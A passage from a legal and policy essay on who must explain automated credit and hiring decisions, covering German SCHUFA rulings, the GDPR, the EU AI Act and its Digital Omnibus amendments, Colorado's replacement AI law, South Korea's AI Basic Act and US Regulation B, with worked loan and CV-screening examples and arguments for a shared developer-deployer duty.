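In the loan example, which belongs in the second row, the software firm has never handled the applicant's data. The bank can't use the model's complexity as an excuse, and under the Austrian judgment a supplier's trade secret doesn't automatically excuse it either. But the bank can't give a judge a formula it has never seen. The GDPR lets data protection authorities demand information from controllers and from processors, which handle data on a controller's behalf, but a firm that only sold the model may be neither.

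The applicant's right to this explanation also depends on how the bank's loan officer uses the score. If she weighs the application herself and treats the score as only one consideration, the decision may fall outside Article 22, and the applicant may lose this right (though the AI Act has a separate one). If she merely signs off on the score, the applicant keeps this right. An applicant can't easily tell which the officer did.

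### How much of SCHUFA's method is secret

In an earlier ruling, Germany's Federal Court of Justice treated SCHUFA's calculation formula as a trade secret and held that SCHUFA didn't have to explain comprehensively how it worked out creditworthiness. *I don't know of any other country with such strict data protection*, a University of Oldenburg interview with the law professor Jürgen Taeger, discusses the ruling.

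On 21 October 2026 the same court decided four new appeals in SCHUFA's favour and sent the cases back to the Higher Regional Court of Dresden, which had ruled for the customers. But Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, reports that the written reasons are much less favourable to SCHUFA than the result. If a score really decided whether a business would deal with someone, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings against each other, and it can't refuse simply by calling the method a business secret.

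The four customers had each received a letter from SCHUFA in 2023. It listed the data on file, the scores that SCHUFA had sent to businesses in the previous twelve months, and a risk rating for each type of data. There are up to six types:

- general data, such as date of birth, gender and number of addresses
- past payment defaults
- credit activity in the last year
- current use of credit
- length of credit history
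- in some cases, address data

These are very large parts. Blasek (2025) reports more than 250 criteria behind SCHUFA's six industry scores, and quotes a description of over 100 criteria as partly hard to explain. The German judges have in effect chosen a size for the building blocks that is manageable for a customer, whereas UNESCO didn't specify a size. Their standard requires much less than the Austrian expert's list but more than a counterfactual, because the customer learns how the parts compare. As in the loan example, the answer will also depend on whom SCHUFA compares the customer with.

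The Wiesbaden administrative court had already ruled, on 19 November 2025, that SCHUFA had to explain the particular factors and weighting behind the score of 85.96% it gave a person whose loan application a lender had rejected. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* contrasts this requirement with the generic explanations SCHUFA was giving at the time.

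The Federal Court of Justice also questioned whether the right covers SCHUFA's "base score". SCHUFA calculates this score only for consumers themselves, so lenders never see it. The doubt is reasonable, because a score that no lender uses can't have affected a lender's decision. But customers are still in something like CK's position, because the score they have is different from the one the lender has. Even a clear explanation of the base score wouldn't show them why a lender refused them.

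### A right that begins with a refusal

Customers can use the right only if an automated decision has affected them, and the courts have had to settle how they can prove it. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), Austria's supreme administrative court, took a strict view on 11 June. A man had asked a credit bureau to explain its scoring, and a lower court had established that a mail-order company once looked up his score. Such companies could automatically refuse to let a customer pay by invoice or in instalments. The bureau questioned whether it was enough that it might "somehow, somewhere, at some time" have contributed to an automated decision about him. The judges ruled that a mere possibility doesn't create the right, and that the lower court had not established that anyone had refused him anything.

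OLG München (2025), a ruling by Munich's higher regional court, took a similar approach to a claim to stop automated scoring. It required the person to show concretely that a business had based its decision entirely or mainly on the score. This is hard for an outsider because the business holds the evidence.

The Federal Court of Justice has made it easier for customers to prove that a score caused a refusal. According to Rijo, it named six higher regional courts that had asked too much of consumers. Hubrig calls the new approach a "lightning and thunder" rule. If SCHUFA sends a business someone's score and a refusal follows immediately, the courts presume that the score caused it, so the customer no longer needs the bank's internal papers.

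Hubrig objects to the condition itself. The Dresden court had wanted SCHUFA to disclose its weighting more or less generally, but people must now be refused a loan or a flat before they can find out how the scoring works. Hubrig thinks this reduces a right of self-determination to a way to limit damage afterwards.

A person about to apply for a mortgage would get more use from the explanation before the bank refuses her than after. Article 15 leaves some room for an earlier explanation, because it requires the information "at least" in cases of automated decision-making. But "at least" sets the minimum that controllers owe, and a court can't easily turn it into a duty to explain every score. People can also see their data before any refusal, so they can correct a wrong entry in time even if they can't learn how much weight it carries.

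A newer ruling also limits access requests. Freshfields' *When is business data personal* reports that in C-526/24, *Brillen Rottler*, the CJEU allowed a controller to refuse even a person's first request if it can show abusive intent, such as artificially creating the conditions for a compensation claim. This is unlikely to affect a customer who only wants to know why a bank refused her.

### The new German rule and the new score

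Germany also has a new legal provision on scoring, section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, which came into force on 20 November 2026. An earlier draft lapsed before parliament could pass it. Blasek's 2025 slides on that reform list what people should be told in clear and simple language: the data used, the weighting of the categories and criteria that most influence the score, how much a lender can learn from the score, and who received it. This is close to what the Federal Court of Justice now expects from SCHUFA.

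Lawmakers can also ban the use of certain data instead of making a company explain how it uses them. Bitkom (2026), a position paper from the German digital industry's association, welcomed the aim of creating legal certainty after the 2023 SCHUFA judgment but objected to the February draft's blanket ban on using address data. With a ban, customers don't have to find out that their address counted against them and then dispute it.

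Since spring 2026, SCHUFA has been moving in stages to a new score with twelve criteria, which it advertises as more transparent. With so few criteria, the company could give customers nearly the whole calculation in a readable form, which would remove much of the dispute over what to leave out. vzbv's June report covers consumer complaints about how transparent and understandable the new score is.

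## How statutes divide the duty between developer and deployer

Data protection law puts the duty to explain on whoever controls the personal data. AI statutes regulate the system, and give separate duties to the company that built it and the company that uses it. The EU's AI Act divides these duties in the most detail, while Colorado and South Korea have shorter laws. American credit law, which is decades older, puts the whole duty on the lender.

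### One rejected candidate

Suppose an employer buys a tool from a software firm to screen applications for a supervisor's job. The tool awards up to 40 points for skills, 40 for experience and 20 for continuity of employment. It uses a language model, which the firm rents from a third company, to read each CV and assign the points. The employer normally interviews anyone who scores 60 or more.

One candidate gets 30 points for skills, 18 for experience and only 4 for continuity, because she spent two years caring for her father. Her total is 52. A recruiter skims the applications below 60, sees no reason to advance hers and sends a rejection.

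The employer knows the cut-off and what the recruiter did. The software firm knows what it told the language model to look for and how the tool performed in tests. Only the model's maker can look inside it, and even its engineers may not be able to explain why the candidate's experience scored 18 points rather than the 26 that would have got her an interview.

Annex III of the AI Act lists filtering job applications as a high-risk use of AI. Article 6(3) exempts some listed systems, such as those that only do preparatory work, but not systems that profile people. Scoring someone's CV is profiling, so the exemption is unlikely to cover application filtering. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) discusses the European Commission's guidelines on the exemption, including for employment.

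### The file for the authorities

Under Article 11, the provider (the AI Act's word for the developer) must write technical documentation before it sells a high-risk system. Annex IV sets the minimum contents. They include:

- the general logic of the system and its algorithms
- the main design choices and the reasons for them
- what the system is meant to optimise, and the relevance of its different parameters
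- how the software components feed into one another
- where the training data came from and how the provider selected them
- the test results

This is the Act's closest equivalent to component understandability. For the screening tool, the file should show that continuity counts for a fifth of the marks, explain why the firm thought that sensible, and describe the language model's role in the tool.

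The required level of detail is less clear. A firm can easily explain the "relevance of the different parameters" when they are three maximum scores, but not when they are the billions of parameters in a language model. An authority would probably accept an account of the main settings. Like UNESCO, the EU doesn't specify how large a part is, although the reference to software components suggests fairly large ones. The file also doesn't have to show what each part contributed to any one person's result, since the firm writes it before the candidate has applied.

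The file is meant for national authorities and, for some systems, outside assessors. Providers of hiring tools normally assess their own systems, so quite possibly nobody outside the firm reads the file unless an authority asks for it. An authority can also demand the source code if documents and tests are not enough to assess the system.

The candidate has no right to see any of this, but a body that enforces equality law might see it on behalf of people like her. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended Article 77 so that bodies protecting fundamental rights request documents through the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for the AI Act. That authority must get the documents from the provider or deployer if necessary. If the continuity score counts against carers, and most carers are women, an equality body would have good reason to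 ask how the firm chose the score.

### Instructions for the employer

Article 13 covers what the software firm must tell the employer. The European Commission's consolidated text, *Article 13*, requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The firm must also supply instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". For the screening tool, these should explain what the 52 points mean, how accurate the tool is, what could make it less accurate, and how recruiters should supervise it. Where appropriate, they should also explain how well the tool works for particular groups.

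The article is mostly about outcomes. A recruiter could use the score properly without knowing how the language model reads a CV. Two items require slightly more. The firm has to describe any technical features that provide information relevant to explaining an output, and the measures that help deployers interpret that output. But the first requirement applies only "where applicable", so if the tool has no such feature, the firm could argue that it has nothing to describe.

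Article 13 also does not clearly cover the candidate's right to an explanation. It ties the required degree of transparency to the duties "set out in Section 3" of the same chapter, which are mainly duties to run and supervise the system. The employer's duty to explain a decision falls outside that section, in Article 86. So the firm could argue that it complied even if its instructions let the recruiter supervise the tool but left her unable to write a decent letter to the candidate. The better reading is probably that to "interpret" a score of 52 requires some idea of what lowered it, but an employer would be wise to require that information in the contract.

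### What the employer owes the candidate

The employer is the deployer, so under Article 26 it must follow the instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, check that the data it enters are relevant, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*, a law firm's summary, also lists two duties to inform people. Before using a high-risk system in the workplace, employers must tell affected workers and their representatives. Deployers that use such a system in decisions about people must tell those people. The second duty applies to the candidate because she is not yet a worker.

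The European Commission's *Article 86* covers explaining the rejection, which is different from telling her about the tool. An affected person can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in reaching the decision and of "the main elements of the decision taken".

This is process-level intelligibility, and it improves on most versions by including the employer's own choices. It includes them because the main elements are those of the decision, not of the system's output. A letter that reported the score of 52 but not the cut-off of 60 would leave out a main element. The role of the AI system includes what the recruiter did with the score. If she never looked at applicants who scored below 60, the employer can't truthfully write that the tool merely assisted her.

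A fair letter would tell the candidate that the tool scored her at 52 and the employer required 60, that her career break and limited experience accounted for most of the missing points, and that a recruiter looked at the application but didn't change the result. It wouldn't have to include the software firm's instructions to the language model.

The right has several conditions:

1. The employer must have taken the decision on the basis of the system's output. A recital in the Act's preamble narrows this to decisions based "mainly" on the output.
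2. The decision must have legal effects or affect the candidate about as seriously. Losing a chance at a job could well qualify.
3. She must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The test is partly subjective, because the wording is "they consider", and a carer who suspects discrimination should meet it easily.
4. No other EU law already gives her the same right.

Because of the last condition, some candidates must rely on data protection law instead. If the tool had rejected her with no real human involvement, she could use the right that the EU's highest court interpreted in the Austrian credit case. Article 86 matters most when a person took part in the decision. In an opinion piece, AlgoSoc argues that the new right may have limited practical effect because it is secondary to the older one and covers only high-risk systems. That seems right for credit scores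 but is less convincing for hiring, where an employer can easily have a recruiter confirm each rejection.

*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the explanation must let people challenge decisions effectively. The Austrian Social Ministry's *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a manual for companies, says people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court. The explanation must be true to serve either purpose. Article 13 requires the software firm's instructions to be "correct". Article 86 doesn't use that word, but it calls for a "meaningful" explanation, and a false one could hardly count as that.

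Enforcement is weaker for the duty to explain than for the duties around it. The Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover for breaching the duties in Article 26, but not for breaching the duty to explain in Article 86. Member states have to set their own penalties for refusing to explain. The exception is companies that the EU's AI Office supervises directly. Under the Digital Omnibus, the Office can fine them for breaking any applicable provision. This could apply to a model maker that builds a screening tool and uses it on its own job applicants, but not to an ordinary employer.

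### Did Article 86 move?

The Digital Omnibus delayed much of this. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, lists employment among the stand-alone uses whose rules were postponed to 2 December 2027. Whether the candidate's right was also postponed depends on how the Act is structured.

Under Article 113 as amended (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 113*), the Act applies from 2 August 2026, with listed exceptions. One exception delays Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which contain Articles 11, 13, 25 and 26, until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and no exception mentions it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) also notes that the Omnibus did not change the general date.

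The start date of Article 86 did not change. The article has applied since 2 August 2026, the date that artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* also gives, but it may not bind the candidate's employer yet.

An employer could argue, though not very strongly, that Article 86 has nothing to apply to until December 2027. Article 6, which makes the uses in Annex III high-risk, is in Section 1, so its start date was moved to then. On this reading, no hiring tool is high-risk before that date. But Annex III already lists hiring tools, and legislators who wanted to delay the Article 86 right could have added it to the exceptions.

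Article 111(2) is a bigger obstacle. Under the amended wording, "this Regulation" applies to operators of high-risk systems on the market before the new date only if the systems' design changes significantly from that date on. "Operators" include deployers, according to the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act. Any screening tool that an employer is using in December 2026 was on the market before December 2027. Read literally, Article 111(2) therefore exempts the employer from the entire Act except its prohibitions, and Article 86 binds no private employer for its first 16 months.

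Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), another law firm's summary, describes the exemption more narrowly, as covering the high-risk requirements that moved. Recital 39 of the Omnibus explains the exemption mostly as a way to let providers keep selling an unchanged product without new obligations or certification. Neither gives much reason to release an employer from explaining a recent decision. The narrower reading also avoids the odd result of a right that is in force but almost nobody can use.

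I still find the literal reading hard to escape, because "this Regulation" is broader than "Chapter III". The result looks accidental. Before the amendment, the exemption and the general date both fell on 2 August 2026, so Article 86 would have applied at once to newly sold tools. The Omnibus moved only the exemption date. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* still give the old date for the exemption, under which Article 86 would cover a tool first sold in autumn 2026.

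A candidate who wants an explanation now should therefore rely on data protection law where she can, and cite Article 86 as well.

The exemption could also outlast December 2027. Under recital 39, once one unit has been lawfully sold, later units of the same type and model are also exempt as long as the design stays the same. A firm could sell one copy of a screening tool in November 2027 and keep selling it for years without an Article 11 file. But software firms change their products often, and replacing the language model would probably count as a significant change. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

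### When the employer becomes the provider

Under Article 25, a deployer takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

A "substantial modification" is a change the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose the provider assessed. Lowering the cut-off from 60 to 55 would not normally qualify if the instructions let employers choose the cut-off. Retraining the tool on the employer's own past hires might qualify, because the new data could introduce a bias the software firm never tested for.

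The third route is the easiest to take by accident. Suppose a recruiter asks a general-purpose chatbot to rank CVs. If the maker did not offer the chatbot for hiring, the recruiter's employer may have changed the chatbot's intended purpose and become the provider of a high-risk system. The employer would then have to give the authorities a complete Annex IV file, including the system's general logic, even though it cannot inspect the system.

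Article 25(2) requires the original provider to cooperate closely with the new provider, hand over the necessary information and give the technical access that the new one can reasonably expect. But this duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A single line in the terms of use could therefore leave the employer responsible for describing the system's parts with no right to learn about them.

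Article 25(4) requires the software firm and the suppliers whose tools or components it builds in to agree in writing on the information and access the firm needs to comply. The Digital Omnibus added both of these duties to the list of breaches with EU-wide fines. This is one of the few places where the amending law tightened the rules on sharing information, although the duties have also moved to December 2027.

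### What the model's maker passes on

Article 53 sets separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as language models. Their makers must keep two sets of documents. The first, which the AI Office and national authorities can request, describes the model's design, how it was trained and what it was trained to optimise. The second is for companies that build the model into their own systems. It must give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to meet their own obligations.

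The software firm gets the second set. Under Annex XII, this must include at a minimum the tasks the model is meant for, its architecture and number of parameters, the format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of its training data, among other things. None of these items explains what any part of the model does. The firm might learn that the model has 70 billion parameters and can accept a CV of any plausible length, but it would still not know why two years of caring lowered this candidate's score by 16 points.

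The firm would have to find that out for itself, for example by removing the career break from the CV and rerunning the tool several times. Article 53 helps a little, since the firm could use a documented limitation to decide what to test.

Makers of most open-source models don't have to produce either set, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Presumably they are exempt because a company can study a published model directly. The research on neurons shows that a determined company can learn a good deal that way, but most software firms that sell hiring tools will not try.

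These duties began on 2 August 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's timeline, makers of models already on sale by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The model's maker already has to inform the software firm, and on paper the employer already owes the candidate an explanation, but the software firm's duty to the employer doesn't start until December 2027.

### Colorado's law and its replacement

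Colorado's law uses the terms "developer" and "deployer." Its 2024 act, SB 24-205, would have required developers to give deployers the documentation needed to understand a high-risk system's outputs. A deployer that turned someone down would have had to state the principal reasons, including how and to what degree the system contributed to the decision.

Colorado has since repealed and replaced that law. Legislators had already delayed it from February to 30 June 2026, and it faced industry criticism and a federal lawsuit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, the state's attorney general confirmed that he would not enforce the old act over the summer.

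The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it. It covers only decisions made on or after its starting date, so a candidate whom a Colorado employer rejects in December 2026 can't use it.

SB 26-189 is narrower. It covers technology that processes personal data and materially influences "consequential decisions", and it drops the old duties to manage risks and assess impacts, according to the law blog Byte Back (2026). The screening tool should qualify if the recruiter relies on its cut-off. Developers must give deployers technical documentation, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), so the software firm still has to inform the employer.

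ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* sets out what the employer must send the candidate within 30 days:

- a plain-language description of the decision and of the role the technology played
- a simple way to request more information, including the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used
- an explanation of her rights and how to use them

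The first item closely resembles what Article 86 provides, but she gets it without asking. Knowing the developer's name is useful because in Europe a candidate may never find out who built the tool. But the list omits the principal reasons that the 2024 act would have required. An employer might describe the decision as "we did not invite you to interview" and the tool's role as "it scored your application", and she would learn nothing about the career break.

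Whether that is enough may depend on the rules the attorney general must adopt. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*, the rules must clarify the disclosure requirements and are due the day the law takes effect. If they require disclosure of the main factors in a result, Colorado's law will be about as demanding as the EU's.

Only the attorney general can enforce Colorado's SB 189, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Mondaq's *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* adds that the law voids contract terms that would indemnify a company for its own discriminatory use of the technology it covers. A software firm therefore can't use such a term to make an employer pay for the firm's discrimination, and an employer can't use one to make the firm pay for the employer's.

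### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, classifies AI used in hiring and loan screening as "high-impact" if it can significantly affect people's rights. Article 3 sets out a general principle that affected people should be able to get a clear and meaningful explanation of the main criteria and principles behind an AI system's result, as far as technically and reasonably possible.

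Article 34 makes part of this a duty for businesses that provide high-impact AI. They must have measures for explaining the final result, the main criteria the system used to reach it, and an overview of the training data, again within technical limits. The result and criteria would give the candidate something like the main elements required by Europe's Article 86. The training data overview goes further, because it concerns how the developer built the tool and would be much the same for every candidate.

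The Act is unusual in how it divides roles. It distinguishes businesses that develop AI from businesses that offer products or services built on someone else's AI, but it calls both AI business operators. A "user" is someone who receives the product or service. The screening firm is plainly an operator. An employer that uses the tool only for its own hiring looks more like a user. The candidate is neither, since the Act has a separate term for people affected by AI.

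On this reading, the software firm must be able to explain the result, but the employer, which set the cut-off and sent the rejection, has no duty of its own under Article 34. The firm could explain why the applicant scored 52 points but perhaps not why the cut-off was 60. An employer that offered the tool to others, as a recruitment agency might, would also be an operator.

"Technically feasible" also gives firms much more leeway than the EU's wording. A firm could plausibly argue that nobody can explain how a large language model arrived at 18 points, but it could hardly argue that about the three categories and their weights. The government has said it will not impose fines for at least the first year.

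### The American credit rule

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, is the oldest of these rules. Under it, an American lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The lender must notify her within 30 days of receiving a completed application. The regulation doesn't mention AI or cover hiring.

Under Regulation B, a lender can't explain a refusal only by saying that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score or that the decision followed its internal policies. If the same rule applied to the screening tool, the employer couldn't lawfully give "you scored below 60" as a complete explanation and would have to name the career break. Colorado's new law doesn't clearly require that much.

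The official commentary on the regulation is more detailed than the AI statutes. When a lender uses a scoring system, the reasons it gives must be factors that the system actually scored. The lender can't omit a principal reason, even if the applicant wouldn't see how it relates to her ability to repay. But it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. It can list "length of credit history" without giving that factor's weight of 0.3 or saying whether a longer history raises or lowers the score.

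The commentary gives lenders two ways to choose a comparison. They can find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. The commentary also accepts other methods that give substantially similar results.

These can give different main reasons for refusing the borrower in the loan example. If the averages for all applicants match those given earlier for the bank's customers, her largest shortfall against them is her short history. Suppose the people who only just passed have an average income of 36, half a missed payment and two years of history, which gives a score of exactly 0. Compared with them, her largest shortfall is her missed payments.

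| Factor | Shortfall against all applicants | Shortfall against those who just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Missed payments | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Years of history | 1.5 | 0.3 |

The lender still has some freedom to choose the first reason, but far less than under a law that doesn't specify the comparison. The second method is also more useful to an applicant who wants to know what kept her from getting a loan.

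Regulation B places the whole duty on the lender. A developer that only sells the lender a model owes the applicant nothing, and the rule doesn't require the developer to inform the lender. The lender must still give specific and accurate reasons, so it has a strong incentive not to buy a model that can't supply them.

### Parts, outcomes or both

Of these jurisdictions, only the EU clearly requires both kinds of explanation. The authorities can get an account of the parts, while the candidate gets an account of the outcome. Regulation B covers only outcomes. Colorado's duty to the candidate also covers the outcome, and whether the documentation that developers owe deployers covers the parts depends on how much technical detail it must contain. South Korea's law is mainly about outcomes but adds an overview of the training data. None of the four entitles the candidate to an account of every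 part.

| Law | Who explains, and to whom | What they must explain | Parts or outcome | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 11 | Software firm to authorities | General logic, design choices, components, data and tests | Parts, at a coarse level | From 2 December 2027 |
| EU, Article 13 | Software firm to employer | How to interpret and use the output | Mostly outcome | From 2 December 2027 |
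| EU, Article 26 | Employer to candidate | That it uses a high-risk system | Neither | From 2 December 2027 |
| EU, Article 86 | Employer to candidate, on request | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Outcome | In force, but perhaps not yet for tools already on sale |
| EU, Article 53 | Model's maker to software firm, and to authorities on request | Capabilities, limitations, architecture and data | Parts, at a coarse level | In force for newer models; from 2 August 2027 for older ones |
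| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Software firm to employer; employer to candidate | Technical documentation; the decision and the technology's role | Outcome for the candidate; unclear for the employer | From 1 January 2027, unless a court delays it |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Software firm, and perhaps not the employer, to affected people | The result, main criteria and an overview of the training data | Mainly outcome | In force, without fines for now |
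| US, Regulation B | Lender to loan applicant; hiring is not covered | Specific principal reasons | Outcome | In force |

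## Who should answer when knowledge is split

Lawmakers have placed the duty to explain on developers, on deployers or on both. One ethical argument for choosing between them starts from explicability, a principle that also appears in the EU expert group's guidelines. In 2018 the philosopher Luciano Floridi and colleagues compared 47 AI principles, drawn from six sets, with the four that bioethicists commonly use: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. The four covered most of the AI principles, but Floridi and colleagues thought AI needed a fifth, explicability, which combines intelligibility (how the AI works) with accountability (who is responsible for the way it works).

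### From "how" to "who"

Knowing how a model works doesn't settle who is responsible for its outcomes. Researchers at Goodfire can describe what many neurons in the Qwen models do, but nobody would hold them responsible if a bank used Qwen to refuse a loan. To identify the responsible company, one also needs a view about what makes a company responsible, such as that it chose the penalty for a missed payment or could have changed it.

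Floridi and colleagues mostly argue in the other direction, that holding someone to account for a bad outcome requires some understanding of why it happened. This is more plausible, because a judge who can't tell whether a wrongful refusal came from the bank's file or the software firm's weights doesn't know which company to blame.

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, treat accountability as an arrangement in which someone gives an account of their conduct to a forum, such as a regulator, which may impose consequences. On this definition, an accountable company owes an explanation because it is responsible, and being able to explain doesn't by itself make a company responsible.

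Explanations can also lead people to blame the wrong party. In *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) argue that a system that gives reasons after the fact can look like an agent that deserves blame, which draws attention away from its developers. They also worry that explanations make the people affected seem to be in control. The bank's letter is open to this criticism because it attributes the outcome to the applicant's conduct ("You would have qualified with no missed payments") and never mentions the firm whose training procedure set the penalty. But most of the evidence that Lima and colleagues cite is about people blaming AI systems whether or not the systems explain themselves, so the extra effect of an explanation is largely conjecture.

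The legal scholars Babic and Cohen argue that the prevailing methods of explaining AI often can't reveal the actual reasons for a decision, and so can't support judgments of blame.

Another way to decide who should answer is to ask who holds power. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) argues that those who exercise governing power owe explanations to the whole political community as well as to the individual. This argument fits a welfare office better than a bank, but it suggests that a company whose model screens candidates for thousands of employers may owe more of an explanation than any one of those employers.

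### The argument for a shared duty

Power may settle who ought to explain, but whoever does it still needs the facts. That is the starting point for an argument that developers and deployers share the duty:

1. Whoever owes an explanation must be able to give it.
2. Explaining a decision takes knowledge of its setting, which the deployer has.
3. Making the explanation faithful takes knowledge of the system's parts, which the developer has or can best obtain.
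4. So neither company can discharge the duty alone.

Research on supply chains, the networks of companies behind an AI system, supports the claims about who knows what. In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum described the "many hands" problem in computing, where so many people contribute to a system that it's hard to hold any of them responsible. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) revisits her analysis for machine learning. Cobbe and colleagues add that the contributors now often work for different companies, each of which runs its own part as a service. A company usually knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom they deal with, but little beyond that. Cobbe and colleagues call this limit the accountability horizon. Providers may not know how customers use a model, and customers typically can't inspect it.

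*How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) finds the same split in hiring, and stresses that discrimination can arise from a combination of parts that each look harmless. Suppose a CV-screening tool gives equally good candidates 62 points if they have worked without a break and 55 if they haven't. The software firm tests it with a cut-off of 50, and both groups get interviews. The employer has too many applicants and sets the cut-off at 60, so only candidates without a break get interviews. The firm doesn't know that the employer raised the cut-off, and the employer doesn't know that the tool takes seven points off for a break.

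The paper also claims that even with full cooperation, no single company could see enough to audit the whole system. That seems too strong. In this example, the two companies would find the problem as soon as they shared what they knew, and the paper recommends audits that trace the whole chain. Its evidence is a review of literature and regulations, and *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) says that empirical documentation of how these companies relate to one another is relatively underdeveloped. The research establishes that knowledge is often split, but not how often companies could fix that by talking to each other.

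The argument also has a logical gap. If neither company can explain alone, one could conclude that neither owes anything. A shared duty follows only if somebody owes the affected person a true explanation. Brian Nougrères (2023), the UN's special rapporteur on privacy, supplies that premise in *Principles of transparency and explainability in the processing of personal data*. She concludes that people affected by AI decisions deserve a clear, simple, complete, truthful and understandable explanation because they need it to defend themselves.

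Brian Nougrères doesn't say who should provide the explanation. Her conclusions require developers to be transparent about how decisions based on AI "are made", but in the loan case the developer makes no decisions. She also cites a 2020 resolution by the Global Privacy Assembly, an international body of data protection authorities, which urges organisations that develop or use AI to identify an accountable person who can hear concerns and start a review. That addition is sensible, because an applicant who got half an explanation from each company would have to fit the halves together herself. One company should answer her, and the other should give that company the information it needs to do so.

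### How much a deployer can check alone

In the loan example, a bank can check what would have changed a result by rerunning the application with different details. It needs the developer's knowledge to check a claim about how the model reached its result, or to explain why a missed payment counts so heavily. Since most laws require only reasons or main elements, a deployer can often provide much of what they require without the developer's help.

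But it can do so only if the system it reruns is the one that made the decision. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, published by the privacy association IAPP on 25 November 2026, Jankov and Piernot point out that companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents or the thresholds. Providers also update or replace the models they host. A candidate rejected in spring might ask for reasons in autumn, when the same CV would get a different score. The developer may therefore help most through routine work, such as keeping the old version available for tests and telling customers when the model changes.

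The problem gets worse when a company can't run the whole chain and must build its explanation from its suppliers' explanations. In *AI Supply Chains*, Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) studied this with an imagined hiring tool built on other companies' services. Each company explains its own model with a straight-line approximation, as LIME does, and the last company multiplies the effects. If a supplier's model adds 2 rating points for each extra year of experience, and the screening tool adds 1.5 points for each rating point, then an extra year adds 3 points to that tool's score.

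If each company overstates its own effect by 10 per cent, the combined figure is 2.2 × 1.65, or about 3.6, which is 21 per cent too high. A candidate who is eight points short would plan for about 2.2 more years of experience when she needs 2.7. With five companies in a row, the same error compounds to 61 per cent.

Real errors don't all point the same way, and Hopkins and colleagues assume random errors that average zero. They prove that the expected squared error can still grow exponentially with the length of the chain. In their simulations with small neural networks, the assembled explanations agreed less with ones made with access to the whole system as the chain got longer and as each model drew on more suppliers. People who followed the assembled explanation also had to change more about themselves to get a different result, because it pointed them in a slightly wrong direction.

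The data were artificial, and each company estimated its explanation from only 50 or 100 samples. More samples would reduce the error. The researchers reasonably assume that cost will keep the last company from querying its suppliers' models hundreds of times for each LIME explanation, but testing one proposed change takes far fewer queries. So a company at the end of a long chain would do better to test a few specific changes on the whole system than to pass on its suppliers' explanations.

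### Deployers who could have said no

If a bank pleads ignorance, the obvious reply is that nobody forced it to use the model. Robbins (2019) argues in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not the system. Many uses of AI need no explanation, but declining a loan application does, so a lender shouldn't leave that decision to opaque machine learning, however accurate it is.

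The premise that whoever owes an explanation must be able to give it doesn't excuse the bank, because the bank made itself unable to explain. Under this premise, a buyer should make sure before signing the contract that it will be able to give the explanations it owes. The employer has its own reasons to do this. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* argues partly from the needs of decision-makers, and a recruiter who can't tell why a candidate scored 52 can't sensibly overrule the score.

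Robbins also claims that explainable AI is redundant. He says an explanation helps only if people already know which considerations are acceptable, in which case they could write those considerations into an ordinary program. The loan formula is a counterexample. A bank can know that income and missed payments are acceptable grounds without knowing how much each should count, and it can get the weights by training on past loans. Robbins has deep learning in mind, so he might accept this model, but it shows that a machine-learned model can use acceptable reasons.

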